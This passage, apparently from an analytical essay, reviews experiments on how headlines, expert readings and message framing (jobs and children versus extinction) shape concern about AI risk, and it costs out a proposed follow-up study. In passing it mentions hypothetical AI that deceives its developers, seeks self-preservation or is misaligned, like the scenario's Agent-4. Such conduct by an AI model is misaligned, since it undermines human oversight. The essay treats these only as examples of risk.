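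Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines about ChatGPT for the view that alarmist coverage often has existential themes. Hoes and Gilardi's own participants saw five headlines of one kind in a row. A newspaper reader would be more likely to see one such headline among many about jobs, schools and share prices, which could have a smaller effect.

Hoes summed up the findings cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The data supports about that much, which is enough to shift the burden of proof to people who claim that such discussion distracts the public from present problems.

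### What experts made of a vivid scenario

Headlines are very different from AI 2027, which runs to 71 pages. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested something closer to it. One of the study's readings came from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. Field chose it as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future, a description that would also fit AI 2027.

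Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on machine learning or had published research on it, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale, then read a short passage chosen at random and rated the statements again.

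Besides Aschenbrenner's essay, the readings were an explanation of the dangers by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI. The *WIRED* article served as the comparison because it didn't mention extinction.

Afterwards the experts were slightly more concerned about AI risk, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article. Field suggested that the experts held firm worldviews that a short reading could not shift. Some saw AI as a tool that people can turn off, while others saw it as an agent that may resist.

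That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Their answers before the reading had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a simple comparison of two passages would reliably detect only a difference of at least about one point. Hoes and Gilardi found effects of a quarter of a point, which would probably have gone unnoticed among Field's experts. Field could compare each person's answers before and after the reading, which helps, but not enough to make a null result convincing.

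The experts also had limited room to become more worried, since 77% agreed before reading anything that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field acknowledged that people who care about the subject may have been more willing to answer the survey. The self-described experts at Soares's Harvard talk barely changed their views either, but there were only ten of them.

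The experts' written objections are more informative than their ratings. When Field asked what they found implausible in the reading, one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another wrote that the author had extrapolated naively from a few data points, and that the same reasoning applied to Moore's law would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. titotal made a similar complaint about AI 2027's timelines model. The experts rated Russell's passage the most convincing, although the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that people who know the field may prefer an explanation to a story.

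Field thought unfamiliarity explained much of the experts' scepticism. Those who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Worry about AI could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

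### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some people who want stricter rules for AI think campaigners should talk less about extinction. *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that campaigners would do better to stress harms close to people's own lives. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote the paper with the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State.

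They give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death. People also underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, which is why Aric Floyd paused the AI 2027 film to explain Covid infections. And extinction stories contain little that people can connect to their own lives, whereas most people have a job or a child, or have a friend who spends too long talking to a chatbot.

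The three groups tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk ranked last in every demographic. From surveys in five countries, the groups also identified two kinds of people, whom they called "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", who seemed especially receptive and likely to take civic action.

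The result fits much of the other evidence, in that people seem to oppose AI more strongly where they can see its effects. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In Jain's survey, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI.

But message tests measure what people say soon after seeing a message, while the paper's claim is about sustained action. The closest thing to evidence of action in the cases above suggests the opposite. An appeal by the YouTube channel Siliconversations for ControlAI, which warns about extinction, led to at least one email to politicians for every 40 views. Those viewers weren't typical, since they had chosen to watch a channel about AI. Still, a campaign doesn't always need typical people, because a message that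 moves 2% of its audience to write to Congress may achieve more than one that 60% find mildly worrying.

The threat to jobs may also feel less personal than the argument assumes. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. That was a large rise, up seven points in a year, but nearly three-quarters were still not worried for themselves. Far more people told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, though the wording of the questions differs too much for a strict comparison.

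The three groups argue that everyday worries would make AI more important politically and create demand for "structural measures" against its risks. Some measures would help with both everyday harms and the dangers described in AI 2027. Independent safety tests, for instance, could cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a model that deceives its developers. But voters angry about layoffs may be satisfied by a jobs guarantee, and those worried about children by an age limit, even though neither measure would have any effect on a misaligned AI like the scenario's Agent-4.

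Campaigners who fear extinction but talk about children also risk being suspected of hiding their real concern. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements about a child's suicide drew that kind of criticism. Public advocates of MIRI's approach say what they believe, but they ask people to act on a danger that ranks low in the test. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners can at least mention extinction without making their audience care less about present harms.

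### After the survey ends

Hoes and Gilardi describe no follow-up, so it is unknown whether their participants still felt differently a week later. Field listed the same limitation. A quarter-point rise in concern is of almost no use to campaigners if it disappears within days.

There is also little evidence about what people do in response to such warnings. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. Signing a petition during a paid survey is in any case much easier than phoning a senator or changing careers.

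These experiments also don't test the effect of repeated warnings, because participants read only one set of headlines or one passage. Outside an experiment, someone might see the AI 2027 film, hear Kokotajlo on a podcast a month later and then read about Coxon. Each warning could reinforce the last, or people could get used to them and stop listening. Viewing-time figures can't show which of these happens.

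An experiment using the AI 2027 film could narrow all three gaps. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch it or a film of the same length on another subject, survey them that day and again a month later, and offer everyone a link for writing to their representative. They could also show some viewers a second film about AI between the two surveys. None of the experiments described here used AI 2027, and Hoes and Gilardi had finished theirs nearly ten months before it came out.

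Comparing the two main groups would take about 360 people in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a quarter-point effect, if people's answers vary as much as those of Field's experts did. To allow for half of them dropping out before the second survey, the researchers would have to start with about 1,450. Paying each person $12 an hour for 45 minutes, and a little more for the follow-up, would cost roughly $15,000 before fees, about a tenth of what 80,000 Hours spent on the film.
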